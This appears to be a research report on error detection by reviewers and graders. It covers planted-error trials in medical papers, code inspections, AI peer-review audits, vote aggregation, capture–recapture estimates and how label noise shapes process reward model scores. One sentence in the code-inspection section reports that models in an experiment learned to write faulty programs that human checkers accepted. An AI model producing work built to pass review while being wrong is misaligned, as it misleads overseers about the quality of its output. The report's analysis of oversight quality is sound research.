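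Referees can also ask the author to explain a step. This resolves many reported gaps, and it revealed the flaw in Wiles's first proof when he couldn't answer a question. A step grader usually has only the written solution, so they may give a step a negative label when they have a similar doubt.

People also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Of the 39 First Proof solutions, 22 needed major revisions or rejection, and most of the solutions that Lightman and colleagues selected for PRM800K had wrong final answers. Editors believe that serious mistakes are much rarer in the papers they handle. Journal referees could therefore have a higher miss rate than people who grade these solutions, though their expertise and extra time should lower it. Nobody has measured how these effects balance, so even an accurate miss rate for journals would not give us one for step labels.

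## Detection rates for known errors in code and manuscripts

Tests with planted errors measure the miss rate directly, which ordinary refereeing does not. If researchers put nine errors into a paper and a reviewer reports three of them, the reviewer has missed six, regardless of any other errors in the paper.

False alarms are harder to count because someone has to check whether each objection to the parts of the paper without known errors is mistaken, and researchers often don't do this.

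### Nine major errors in a medical paper

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) tested reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names and changed the titles. The trials compared ways of organising clinical work, so reviewers from any specialty could judge them. Reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, had three weeks for each and received no pay.

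*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, missing 71%, 70% and 67% of them. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review and predatory publishers, reports that between 418 and 522 of the 607 reviewers who joined the trial reviewed each paper. Those who left after the first paper had found 2.11 errors in it on average, while those who continued had found 2.67, so the later averages probably make BMJ reviewers look slightly better than they were.

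Reviewers also differed a lot in how many errors they found. For the first paper, *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors. If every reviewer had an independent 29% chance of finding each of the nine errors, the standard deviation would be about √(9 × 0.29 × 0.71), or 1.4. The extra spread would arise if reviewers had different detection rates, with roughly two-thirds of them between 13% and 44%. It could also arise if some reviewers stopped looking sooner than others.

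Biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned its participants, was the error reviewers found most often in all three papers. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to expect reviewers to catch most major errors, especially those concerning the study's context.

### What training changed

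After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and the last received no training. The second paper followed two to three months later, and the third paper about six months after that.

| Group | Major errors found, second paper | Major errors found, third paper | Recommended rejecting the second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
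| Self-taught | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |

Training helped reviewers find up to one more error in the second paper. By the third paper the difference had shrunk, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' earlier scores and for multiple comparisons. Even the best group average was only 3.37 errors, or 37% of those planted. Most workshop attendees had expected their reviews to improve.

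The trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, which was right for papers this bad. But the trial included no sound papers. The reviewers may have become better at recognising bad papers, or they may have become stricter and would have rejected more good papers too.

More recent evidence on training is still limited. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* summarises a 2023 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses health research. The review includes ten randomised trials, but only one measured how many errors reviewers found. In that trial, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7, a difference of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). Cochrane has little confidence in this result.

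These figures almost certainly come from the third paper in the BMJ trial. The number of reviewers, 418, matches the smallest group reported for that trial, 2.7 matches its untrained reviewers, and 3.25 lies between its two trained groups. So the review doesn't independently confirm the BMJ result. It did find moderately strong evidence that emails reminding reviewers to use reporting checklists have little or no effect on how completely papers report their methods and results.

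### Missing an error or stopping early

A reviewer who has found a few fatal flaws has little reason to look for more. In a letter to Times Higher Education, Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, described stopping early for this reason. Greenhalgh had reviewed a paper containing eight planted errors for a BMJ experiment. None of the roughly 300 reviewers reported more than five. Greenhalgh's report listed three fatal flaws and offered a closer look if the journal wanted one, but the journal never asked. The other errors were presumably counted as missed, though Greenhalgh might have found some of them with more time.

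Schroter and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their trial, but it can't explain all the misses, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. If the low counts came only from reviewers who had already decided to reject the paper, the others should have reported more. About a quarter of the untrained reviewers did not recommend rejecting the second paper, despite its nine major errors.

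Some reviewers also discovered through literature searches that the papers came from published articles. A few assumed that the papers must therefore be good, while others realised that somebody had tampered with them and looked harder for errors. The first reaction would lower the detection rate and the second would raise it, but nobody can tell from the averages which had more effect.

### Inspecting code without knowing the total

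Software developers often inspect each other's code before testing it. Usually, each reviewer reads the code alone, and then the team meets to collect the defects. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) mentions claims that inspections find 50% to 90% of defects. Any such percentage depends on an estimate, because nobody knows how many defects real code contains.

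Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, faced this problem at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run). The researchers considered three ways to compare how much different inspections missed:

- They could assume that all the code had the same number of defects per thousand lines. They could do this at any time, but the assumption is inaccurate.
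- They could estimate the undiscovered defects from the overlap between reviewers. This didn't suit their data, partly because reviewers often found completely different defects.
- They could follow the code through testing and use, counting the defects that appeared later. This would be the most accurate method, but the results would arrive long after the project ended, and some defects might never appear.

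Over 18 months, the researchers studied 88 code inspections. One or two teams inspected each piece of code, and each team had one, two or four reviewers chosen at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. When two teams inspected the same code, its author sometimes repaired the defects found by the first team before the second team began. The researchers relied on the number of defects found, so the experiment compares inspection procedures but doesn't provide detection rates for individuals or teams.

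None of these changes significantly affected the number of defects found, although requiring repairs between inspections made the process much longer. The lack of difference is clearest between teams of two and four. The researchers stopped assigning code to a single reviewer after seven inspections, and according to Laitenberger and colleagues' account of the experiment, teams of two and four were both significantly more effective than one reviewer.

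In a follow-up, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues tried to explain why inspections with the same procedure had such different results. The reviewers, the author and the piece of code together accounted for much more of the variation than team size or the number and order of inspections did. The researchers concluded that developers should look for better ways to detect defects instead of rearranging the process.

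This doesn't show how much better some reviewers were than others. The researchers counted the defects found, and that count rises with the number of defects in the code. Larger pieces of code tended to yield more (the correlation was 0.40). A mediocre team reviewing a careless author's code could therefore find more defects than an excellent team reviewing clean code.

### Detection rates when researchers make their own list

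Researchers can study natural errors by finding as many as possible in advance, then measuring how many of them reviewers find. McCarthy, Porter and colleagues did this with software specifications in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*. In 1995, seven teams of three graduate students inspected a specification for a water-level monitor, with 42 known faults, and one for a car's cruise control, with 26. The researchers defined the individual detection rate as the share of known faults that one student found, and the team rate as the share that the team found.

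Undiscovered faults are a problem here, as they are with published proofs, because both detection rates will be too high if the list of known faults leaves out ones that reviewers also tend to miss.

McCarthy and colleagues tested whether a team meeting finds more faults than a second period of reading alone, but after one run they had too little data to say which inspection method worked best. In an earlier study of design inspections, only about 5% of faults were first found at the meeting, but code inspections at the same company averaged 33%. In the 40% of those code inspections for which the researchers had notes, only 30% of the faults first found at meetings came out of a visible discussion. Some reviewers apparently treated the earlier reading as preparation and did most of their searching at the meeting.

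### Giving reviewers something to do

Laitenberger and colleagues tested whether instructions for reading code could help. Inspectors often work from a checklist of yes-or-no questions. These questions tend to reflect defects the organisation has seen before, seldom explain how to find the answer, and don't require inspectors to record how they reached it. In perspective-based reading, an inspector instead examines the code as one of the people who will work with it, such as a tester, and produces something in the process, which might be test cases, a description of what the code does or a diagram of which parts call which others.

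In three studies with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, pairs of inspectors found more distinct defects with perspective-based reading than with checklists, at a lower cost per defect. The researchers call the studies quasi-experiments because they lacked the full control of a randomised experiment. Still, the result fits the Lucent studies' conclusion that how people search matters more than how a company arranges the inspection. The equivalent in step grading would be asking graders to recompute a value or write out a theorem's conditions, instead of only asking whether a step looks right. That might reduce misses, but it would take longer, and these studies don't show how well it would work on mathematics.

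These developers and students all inspected text that people had written. AI-written code may be harder to inspect, since the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to write faulty programs that people accepted.

### AI reviewers and planted errors

Researchers now use planted errors to test AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven versions of AI models and commercial reviewing tools. The best, GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93.

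Litvak created the seven remaining errors by deleting information. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statements that the authors had registered their plans in advance and had reported all their measures. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors selected the results that suited them, but none of the systems flagged this possibility.

The systems that caught more errors generally also made more comments. The best one made 512 comments on the ten papers, so more than 400 were probably not about a planted error. Some of these may be valid criticisms of the original papers and others false alarms, but Litvak did not check them. Another AI model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and a person only spot-checked its decisions, so the scores may be slightly off.

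Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, investigated false alarms. They planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Twelve AI reviewers read four versions of each paper, one unaltered and three with up to four planted errors each, except that one reviewer read only the astrophysics papers. The table shows the highest detection rate that any reviewer achieved for each kind of error.

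| Kind of planted error | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that don't agree | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 75.6% | 91.1% |
| General problems, such as contradictions | 82.2% | 84.4% |
| Misrepresented citations | 46.7% | 60.0% |

Across all error types, the systems detected between 1.1% and 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and between 1.7% and 81.1% in machine learning. Citation errors were the hardest to detect, as they often are for human referees. In astrophysics, Skepthical detected 46.7% of them, while no other system exceeded 26.7%. Skepthical was also the only system that always retrieved and read the cited papers.

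Longer instructions helped some AI reviewers much more than training helped the BMJ's reviewers. Claude Code, a coding agent, found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 61.0% when given long, detailed instructions. It could run calculations in both cases, but with the short request it only read the paper and replied, while with the longer instructions it wrote programs to check the numbers.

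Objections to the mathematics were the least reliable on the unaltered papers. In astrophysics, 30% of the stronger systems' mathematical objections were clearly false, and in machine learning 67% were, compared with 3% of their objections about general problems. Half of all the false objections in both fields were about mathematics.

Zubeldia and colleagues calculated the share of objections that were false, which isn't comparable with the false-alarm rate for step labels. On a paper with no mathematical errors, that share would be 100% even if a system had objected to just one equation out of hundreds. General objections may be false less often partly because nearly every paper has some real weakness. The researchers built Skepthical and used its mathematics checker to decide which mathematical objections were false, which could favour their system.

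Neither study had people review the same papers as the AI systems, so the results can't show whether AI reviewers find more errors than human ones. The BMJ reviewers found about 30% of the errors, but they were reading different papers with different errors. The AI systems date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Researchers can raise or lower a detection rate by choosing easier or harder errors. The models caught almost every error in Litvak's first set, so Litvak replaced it with subtler errors, including the deletions. The final score of 71 therefore depends partly on how hard Litvak made the test. Almost every system that Zubeldia and colleagues tested detected errors more often when they were more severe.

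Natural errors have usually survived at least one check by the author, who may have removed the obvious ones. Planted errors haven't been through that check and may stand out because they conflict with the surrounding text. Still, a researcher who understands a paper well can plant an error that is harder to find than most natural ones. The proportions of different types of natural error are also unknown, so a test with equal numbers of each type could overstate reviewers' weakness if the types they miss are rare in practice, or understate it if those types are common.

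People did far worse with natural errors. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues asked 260 people to look for contradictions in the tables and figures of a published study of stem-cell treatment for heart failure. Participants missed 95.3% of the article's 39 known contradictions, and 62% of participants found none.

Some of the errors were simple arithmetic. One measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539, but the table gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7. 82% of participants missed even the contradiction that was noticed most often. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a negative score on a heart-failure severity scale that has no negative values.

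This doesn't prove that natural errors are harder to find than planted ones. Half of the participants were medical students, and those who reported their time spent a median of 20 minutes on the article. Only 30% described looking for contradictions in both of the first two tables, although the researchers had told everyone to examine the tables and figures. Participants who had published research and spent at least the median time did better but still found only 11.5% of the contradictions. Cole and colleagues had also chosen the article because it contained so many.

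The study also shows that a list of natural errors can easily be incomplete. The researchers had found 37 contradictions in a long analysis before the study began. The participants missed most of these but found two more.

### What the rates suggest about step grading

The BMJ reviewers' miss rate of about 70% can't be applied directly to step graders. Unlike step graders, reviewers choose which flaws to mention and may leave out some they noticed. The BMJ errors were flaws in the methods of medical trials, and finding them takes different knowledge from checking an inference. Many step graders also have a reference solution to compare with, which the BMJ reviewers lacked.

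The available estimates of accuracy are much higher for step grading. The agreement figures for ProcessBench suggest its doctoral-level graders labelled flawed solutions correctly about 76% to 87% of the time, depending on the problem set. But those estimates come from solutions the graders could agree on, and they depend on the label being right when three graders agree.

A reviewer can miss most errors and still judge the whole document correctly. If a reviewer had an independent 29% chance of finding each of nine errors, they would find at least one 95% of the time. If reviewers' detection rates vary enough to explain the spread in the BMJ results, the figure is about 86%. Finding one error may be enough to reject a bad paper, but a first-error label requires the grader to find a particular error. A grader with the same detection rate would find it 29% of the time. When they missed it,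 they would often mark a later step instead, or pass the solution if it contained no other error.

Developers could measure their own graders' miss rate by mixing solutions with planted errors into ordinary work without telling graders which solutions had been altered. The planted errors should be about as common as real ones, because people tend to miss more when errors are rare. They should also resemble the model's own mistakes. For example, developers could copy a wrong step from one of the model's failed solutions into a correct one. To measure false alarms, they would also need to include correct solutions that they had checked very carefully, since graders may mark errors in those too.

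## What extra graders and review rounds recover

For most datasets of step labels, more than one person reads at least some of the solutions, since a second reader may catch what the first one missed. How much this improves the labels depends on how the project combines them and on whether the readers make different mistakes.

### Majority voting

Suppose three graders label a step correct or wrong, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), so it is right 89.6% of the time. With five such graders, the majority would be right 94.2% of the time.

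If the graders all mislabel the same 20% of steps, the majority is right only 80% of the time, however many graders vote. Voting can even lower accuracy. Suppose each grader is right on 95% of the easy steps, which make up 70% of the total, and on 45% of the hard ones. Each grader is right 80% of the time overall, and the majority of three is right only 82% of the time. Most graders are wrong on the hard steps, so adding graders makes a wrong majority more likely there, and overall accuracy would fall to 70% with a very large number of graders. Step grading probably has some of this problem, because the disagreements in ProcessBench clustered on hard solutions.

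Experiments on other tasks also found that combining ratings improves accuracy less than it would if raters' errors were independent. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online raters check 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual accuracy. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about 5.5 ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. A majority of five raters with the same individual accuracy and independent errors would have been right about 90% of the time. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that voting with up to three answers per question raised accuracy from 43.5% to 49.9%. Voting brought no gain on two of their three sets of questions about detecting deception.

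Repeated verdicts from one AI model are an extreme case, because they share the model's blind spots. In *Hard2Verify*, taking the majority of up to 16 quick verdicts from a small model was hardly better than using one. Letting the same model reason for longer raised its score on step labels from about 60 to 71 out of 100. The researchers suspect that checking a proof takes sustained thought, which several rushed judgments can't replace. The same could be true of people.

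A project that can make only a few extra checks can concentrate them on close votes. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) proves that, with an odd number of judges, replacing one vote can change the result only if the margin is one. On programming problems with seven judges, a further check on 16.2% of the items raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. But checking close votes can't catch an error that every grader missed, because the vote on it is unanimous.

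### Flagging a step when anyone objects

A project can also flag a step as soon as any grader objects. Take three graders who each miss 30% of wrong steps and flag 2% of correct ones, and let them check 1,000 steps, 50 of which are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the expected results are:

| Rule | Wrong steps missed, out of 50 | Correct steps flagged, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 15 | 19 |
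| Majority of three | 11 | 1 |
| Any of the three objects | 1 | 56 |

Majority voting removes nearly all the false alarms but recovers only about four of the 15 missed errors, because two graders have to notice the same one. Flagging a step whenever any grader objects recovers almost all the missed errors, but more than half of the flagged steps are correct. An expert could then check the roughly 105 flagged steps instead of all 1,000. If graders tend to miss the same errors, flagging on a single objection recovers fewer of them than the table shows.

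*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule on AI graders. A model checks a whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof if any check finds an error. On 1,000 solutions to Olympiad-level problems, GPT-5-mini's miss rate for whole proofs fell from about 34% with a single check to 18%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 8% to 15%. Some of the improvement may come from the model reading shorter pieces more closely. Majority voting made almost no difference in these experiments.

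### Weighting graders by their estimated accuracy

A majority vote counts a careless grader as much as a careful one. The Dawid–Skene method, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1979, estimates how accurate each grader is without needing the true labels. For step labels it works like this:

1. Make a first guess at the true label of every step, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as true, and calculate each grader's miss rate and false-alarm rate as well as the share of steps that are wrong.
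3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each step is wrong.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the current estimates are that 5% of steps are wrong, that grader A misses 10% of wrong steps and flags 1% of correct ones, and that graders B and C each miss 60% and flag 5%. A flags a step that B and C accept. The two possibilities have these weights:

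- The step is wrong: 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0162.
- The step is correct: 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0086.

The probability that the step is wrong is 0.0162 / (0.0162 + 0.0086), or about 65%, so A's judgment outweighs the other two. If only B had objected, the probability would have been about 3%.

The calculation multiplies the graders' rates together, which is valid only if their mistakes are independent given the true label. Suppose graders B and C both overlook divisions by zero and A catches them. The majority accepts these steps, so the method counts A's objections as false alarms, gives A less weight in the next round, and can end up rating the most accurate grader as the worst.

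The method also needs enough data. Two graders can label a step in four combinations, which give three independent frequencies, but there are five unknown rates to estimate. Three graders give seven frequencies for seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate the rates but not to test whether the graders' mistakes are independent. Miss rates are especially uncertain when errors are rare, since a grader who has labelled 100 steps may have seen only five wrong ones. The basic method also assumes each grader's error rates are the same on easy and hard steps. Including some steps whose correct labels are already known would help with all of these problems, provided those steps resemble the rest.

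### Estimating how many errors remain

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. This is called capture–recapture, and it works on errors too. If two graders find n₁ and n₂ errors and m of these are the same, then:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one grader finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. The second grader found 8 of the first grader's 12, which suggests a detection rate of two-thirds. The second grader's 10 errors should then be two-thirds of the total, which gives 12 × 10 / 8 = 15 errors. Together the graders found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors, so about one remains unfound.

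The formula assumes that a grader is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other grader found it. In practice, both graders tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low. Suppose a set of solutions contains 15 easy errors, which each grader finds 80% of the time, and 15 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each grader finds 13.5 errors on average, and 9.75 of those are found by both. The formula then estimates about 19 errors in total. The graders have found about 17 between them, so only about 2 seem to remain, when the actual number is about 13.

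Other problems push the estimate up. If one grader concentrates on calculations and the other on citations, they find few of the same errors, and the estimate is much too high. False alarms also raise it. In the first example, if two of each grader's unshared objections were mistaken, the graders found 10 and 8 real errors, with 8 in common, so the estimate should be 10 instead of 15.

The earlier estimate that roughly 27% of Uesato and colleagues' right-answer solutions might be flawed comes from this formula, so it would be too low if some errors are hard for both graders to catch.

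Software developers use such estimates to decide whether to inspect a document again. According to *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999), researchers at Bell Labs were the first to use capture–recapture in inspections, on requirements and designs. Nobody knew how many defects those documents contained, so the Bell Labs studies couldn't show whether the estimates were accurate. Later researchers tested the models on documents with known defects and proposed new formulas for inspectors whose findings are not independent.

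El Emam and colleagues used a simpler method, asking 30 professional developers at Bosch Telecom what percentage of the defects in some code they thought they had found. If a developer had found 15 defects and guessed that this was 75% of them, the implied total was 20. The median error of these implied totals was zero, and using them to decide whether to inspect the code again worked better than never reinspecting. Any one developer could still have been far off, because a median of zero means only that guesses above and below the truth balanced out. But asking graders for such a guess would take almost no effort, and it needs only one grader.

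### Review rounds in two benchmarks

Some projects have graders respond to each other instead of just counting their votes. For LSR-Ben, the benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning, Sun and colleagues had three annotators mark the first wrong step in each solution and explain the error. If the annotators didn't all agree, they went through two more rounds. In the first, each annotator read the others' labels and reasons, then either accepted another annotator's label or wrote a rebuttal. In the second, they read the rebuttals and decided whether to change their own labels.

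Sun and colleagues discarded solutions if all three annotators still gave different labels, or if the annotators judged them correct despite a wrong final answer. These made up about 15% of the total. The researchers don't report the two groups separately. A figure for the second group would have been useful, because most of those solutions would contain grading errors that survived the whole procedure.

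Even after the exchanges, the annotators agreed less often on flawed solutions than on correct ones. In physics, for example, all three agreed on 79.9% of flawed solutions and 93.4% of correct ones. Sun and colleagues report no agreement figures from before the exchanges, so we can't tell how many labels the rebuttals changed or whether the changes were improvements.

Hard2Verify took much more work per solution. It contains 1,860 steps from 200 solutions that three leading models of 2025 wrote for recent Olympiad-level problems. Each solution went through an initial annotation and three rounds of review, which took 52 annotators over 500 hours in total.

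The first annotation took an average of 90 minutes per solution and the review took 63. That makes 510 hours for 200 solutions, which matches the reported total only if the 63 minutes cover all three review rounds. Each round would then have averaged about 21 minutes, less than a quarter of the first annotator's time. That may be enough to check a written objection, but it is little time to search a difficult proof for errors the first annotator missed. The researchers don't report how many labels each round changed.

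### Does discussion find the truth?

Graders who talk to each other nearly always end up agreeing more. They may have found the right answer or given in to whoever was most confident. One way to tell is to have two separate groups discuss the same material. If discussion helps graders find the right answer, the two groups' grades should also move closer together.

Discussion among peer reviewers doesn't seem to make their scores more reliable. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* cites studies in which discussion raised agreement within each group but did not raise, and often lowered, agreement between groups. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* describes similar findings on grant panels, where discussion reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable. Discussion may also change few decisions. According to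 *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, some studies estimate that it moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

*Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, a review of studies of COVID-19 policies, gives a more favourable picture. Three reviewers rated each study's methods independently and then agreed on a rating. The agreed rating matched the lowest individual one in 21 of 27 cases and was one level higher in the other six. The researchers take this as a sign that discussion reveals real problems, since one reviewer's objection convinced the others. But the others may have deferred to the harshest reviewer, and there was no independent standard to show which happened.

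Discussion should help people who grade reasoning steps more than it helps grant reviewers. A grader who objects to a step can usually point to a false equation or a missing case that the others can check, whereas no calculation can settle whether a proposal is exciting. LSR-Ben's written reasons make it possible to check such objections to steps, but they are less useful when graders disagree about how much a solution must explain.

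### Graders helped by model critiques

A model that writes critiques can find errors that human graders miss. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) with CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model they trained to critique code. Contractors inserted bugs into AI-written programs so that the researchers would know which bugs to look for. Other contractors reviewed each program, typically for about 50 minutes. They caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did, partly because they made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the libraries the code used.

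On programs with naturally occurring bugs, contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than those working alone. They also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

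McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who rated flawless answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison favors the critiques, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. If it reported problems in a quarter of the answers, 24% of those would be 6% of all the answers, the same as the rate without critiques. The contractors might also have accepted some wrong objections.

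In experiments by Jain and colleagues, raters' accuracy depended on what an AI fact-checker showed them about 280 sentences on which it was unsure. When it showed only search results and quotations, raters were more accurate on the sentences it had judged correctly (79.3%, compared with 71.3% without help) and did no worse on the others. When it also showed its reasoning and verdict, raters did better still where it was right but significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. After raters had gained experience, the quotations stopped helping, and a version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate than they were alone.

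Xu and colleagues found the same weakness with GPT-5-mini on the questions where it was least confident. People mostly copied its good suggestions rather than catching its bad ones. Seeing its two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but the 5.3-point rise where it was wrong was not statistically significant.

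Shared critiques can also make people agree without making them accurate. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a tiny pilot in which four people who read the same AI critique rated a conference submission 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. This could be anchoring, in which people stay close to the first opinion they see. Graders can avoid this by recording their own label before reading the critique. Dekoninck and colleagues took another precaution with the Open Proof Corpus by leaving out the model's verdict.

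Recent models find errors that expert graders have missed. Huang and colleagues reviewed cases where a model rejected a proof that human graders had given full marks. The proofs came from a set published with *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which recommends automatic grading to supplement human checking. The table shows what the objections turned out to be.

| Model | Critical error | Minor error | Baseless objection |
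|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the three stronger models, 27 of the 50 apparent false alarms were critical errors that the human graders had missed. Huang and colleagues were judging their own method and counted hard-to-fill gaps as critical, so a more lenient expert might count fewer. The models may also have flagged some of the same proofs, which would leave fewer than 27 distinct errors. The graders who missed these errors were experts, and a majority vote of similar experts might have missed them too. The smallest model would have been little help to a grader, who would have had to dismiss 18 of its 20 flags.

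Strong critics still raise false alarms, sometimes for the same reasons as people. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts checked 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs, and confirmed 26. In the other three cases, the proofs had proved exactly what the problem asked for, but the judge had compared them with a longer human proof that covered an extra case.

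## How wrong labels change what a reward model learns

Some labels stay wrong even after votes, reviews and critiques, and the PRM trains on them too. If we know how often graders make each kind of mistake, we can calculate the scores that training pushes the PRM toward.

### From error rates to scores

A PRM can't always tell from the text whether a step is right. Take all the steps that look alike to it, and let q be the share of them that are correct, which makes q the probability that any one of them is correct. Let a be the graders' miss rate and b their false-alarm rate. A step can then get the label "correct" in two ways:

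- The step is correct and the grader accepts it, which has probability (1 − b)q.
- The step is wrong and the grader misses the error, which has probability a(1 − q).

Adding the two gives the share of these steps that graders label correct:

(1 − b)q + a(1 − q) = a + (1 − a − b)q

In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove a more general version in which error rates can differ from item to item.

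Developers usually train process reward models (PRMs) with a cross-entropy penalty. If the PRM gives a step the score r, the penalty is −log r when the label is "correct" and −log(1 − r) when it is "wrong". If graders label a share p of steps correct, the average penalty on those steps is −p log r − (1 − p) log(1 − r), which is smallest when r = p. Suppose a share q of the steps are actually correct, and graders mislabel wrong steps at rate a and correct steps at rate b. Then p = a + (1 − a − b)q, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, the score approaches a + (1 − a − b)q instead of q.

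The first term, a, is the lowest possible score. Steps that are certainly wrong get this score because graders pass a share a of them. Steps that are certainly correct get the highest score, 1 − b, because graders reject a share b of them. The factor 1 − a − b is the difference between the two scores. With a miss rate (a) of 30% and a false-alarm rate (b) of 3%, every score falls between 0.30 and 0.97.

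The squeeze doesn't change the order of the scores if a and b are the same for all steps and add up to less than 1, because a step with a higher q still gets a higher score. If they add up to exactly 1, every step gets the same score and the labels carry no information. If they add up to more than 1, the order reverses.

Wrong labels affect cut-offs more than they affect the order in which a model ranks steps. With the error rates above, a developer who accepts every step scoring over 0.5 would accept steps that are only 30% likely to be correct. Menon and colleagues show that when the two error rates are equal, 0.5 is the only cut-off that still matches the true probability that a step is correct. Lightman and colleagues used a stricter cut-off when their large PRM labelled data for smaller models. They counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave the negative label a probability above 20%, because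 they had noticed that the PRM was slightly biased towards positive labels.

### A thousand steps

Suppose graders with these error rates label 1,000 steps, of which 100 are wrong. They flag 70 of the wrong steps and 27 of the 900 correct ones, or 97 in all. They accept the other 30 wrong steps and 873 correct ones.

The number of flagged steps is very close to the number of real errors, even though 57 labels are wrong, so a developer who checked only the total would miss the mistakes. Only 3% of the accepted steps are wrong, but 28% of the flagged steps are correct, and the flagged steps are the PRM's only examples of errors. If the 27 false alarms have something in common, such as an unfamiliar method, the PRM will learn to give that method lower scores.

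### Scoring whole solutions

To choose between solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores into one score per solution. Suppose a PRM gives 0.97 to every correct step and 0.30 to an ordinary error, as the formula predicts. Suppose also that graders miss one kind of error 90% of the time, so the PRM gives it 0.90. The table compares three ways of combining the scores. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of the n step scores.

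| Solution | Product | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 10 steps | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 steps, one ordinary error | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 10 steps, one error graders usually miss | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Correct, 40 steps | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 40 steps, one ordinary error | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.94 |

Multiplying step scores penalizes longer solutions. The correct 40-step solution scores 0.30, far below the flawed ten-step solution's 0.68. A correct solution scores lower than that flawed one once it has 13 steps, and lower than the solution with an ordinary error once it has 49. With perfect labels, every clearly correct step would score 1, and adding more of them would not lower the score. The penalty here comes entirely from false alarms, which compound with length as they do for a human grader.

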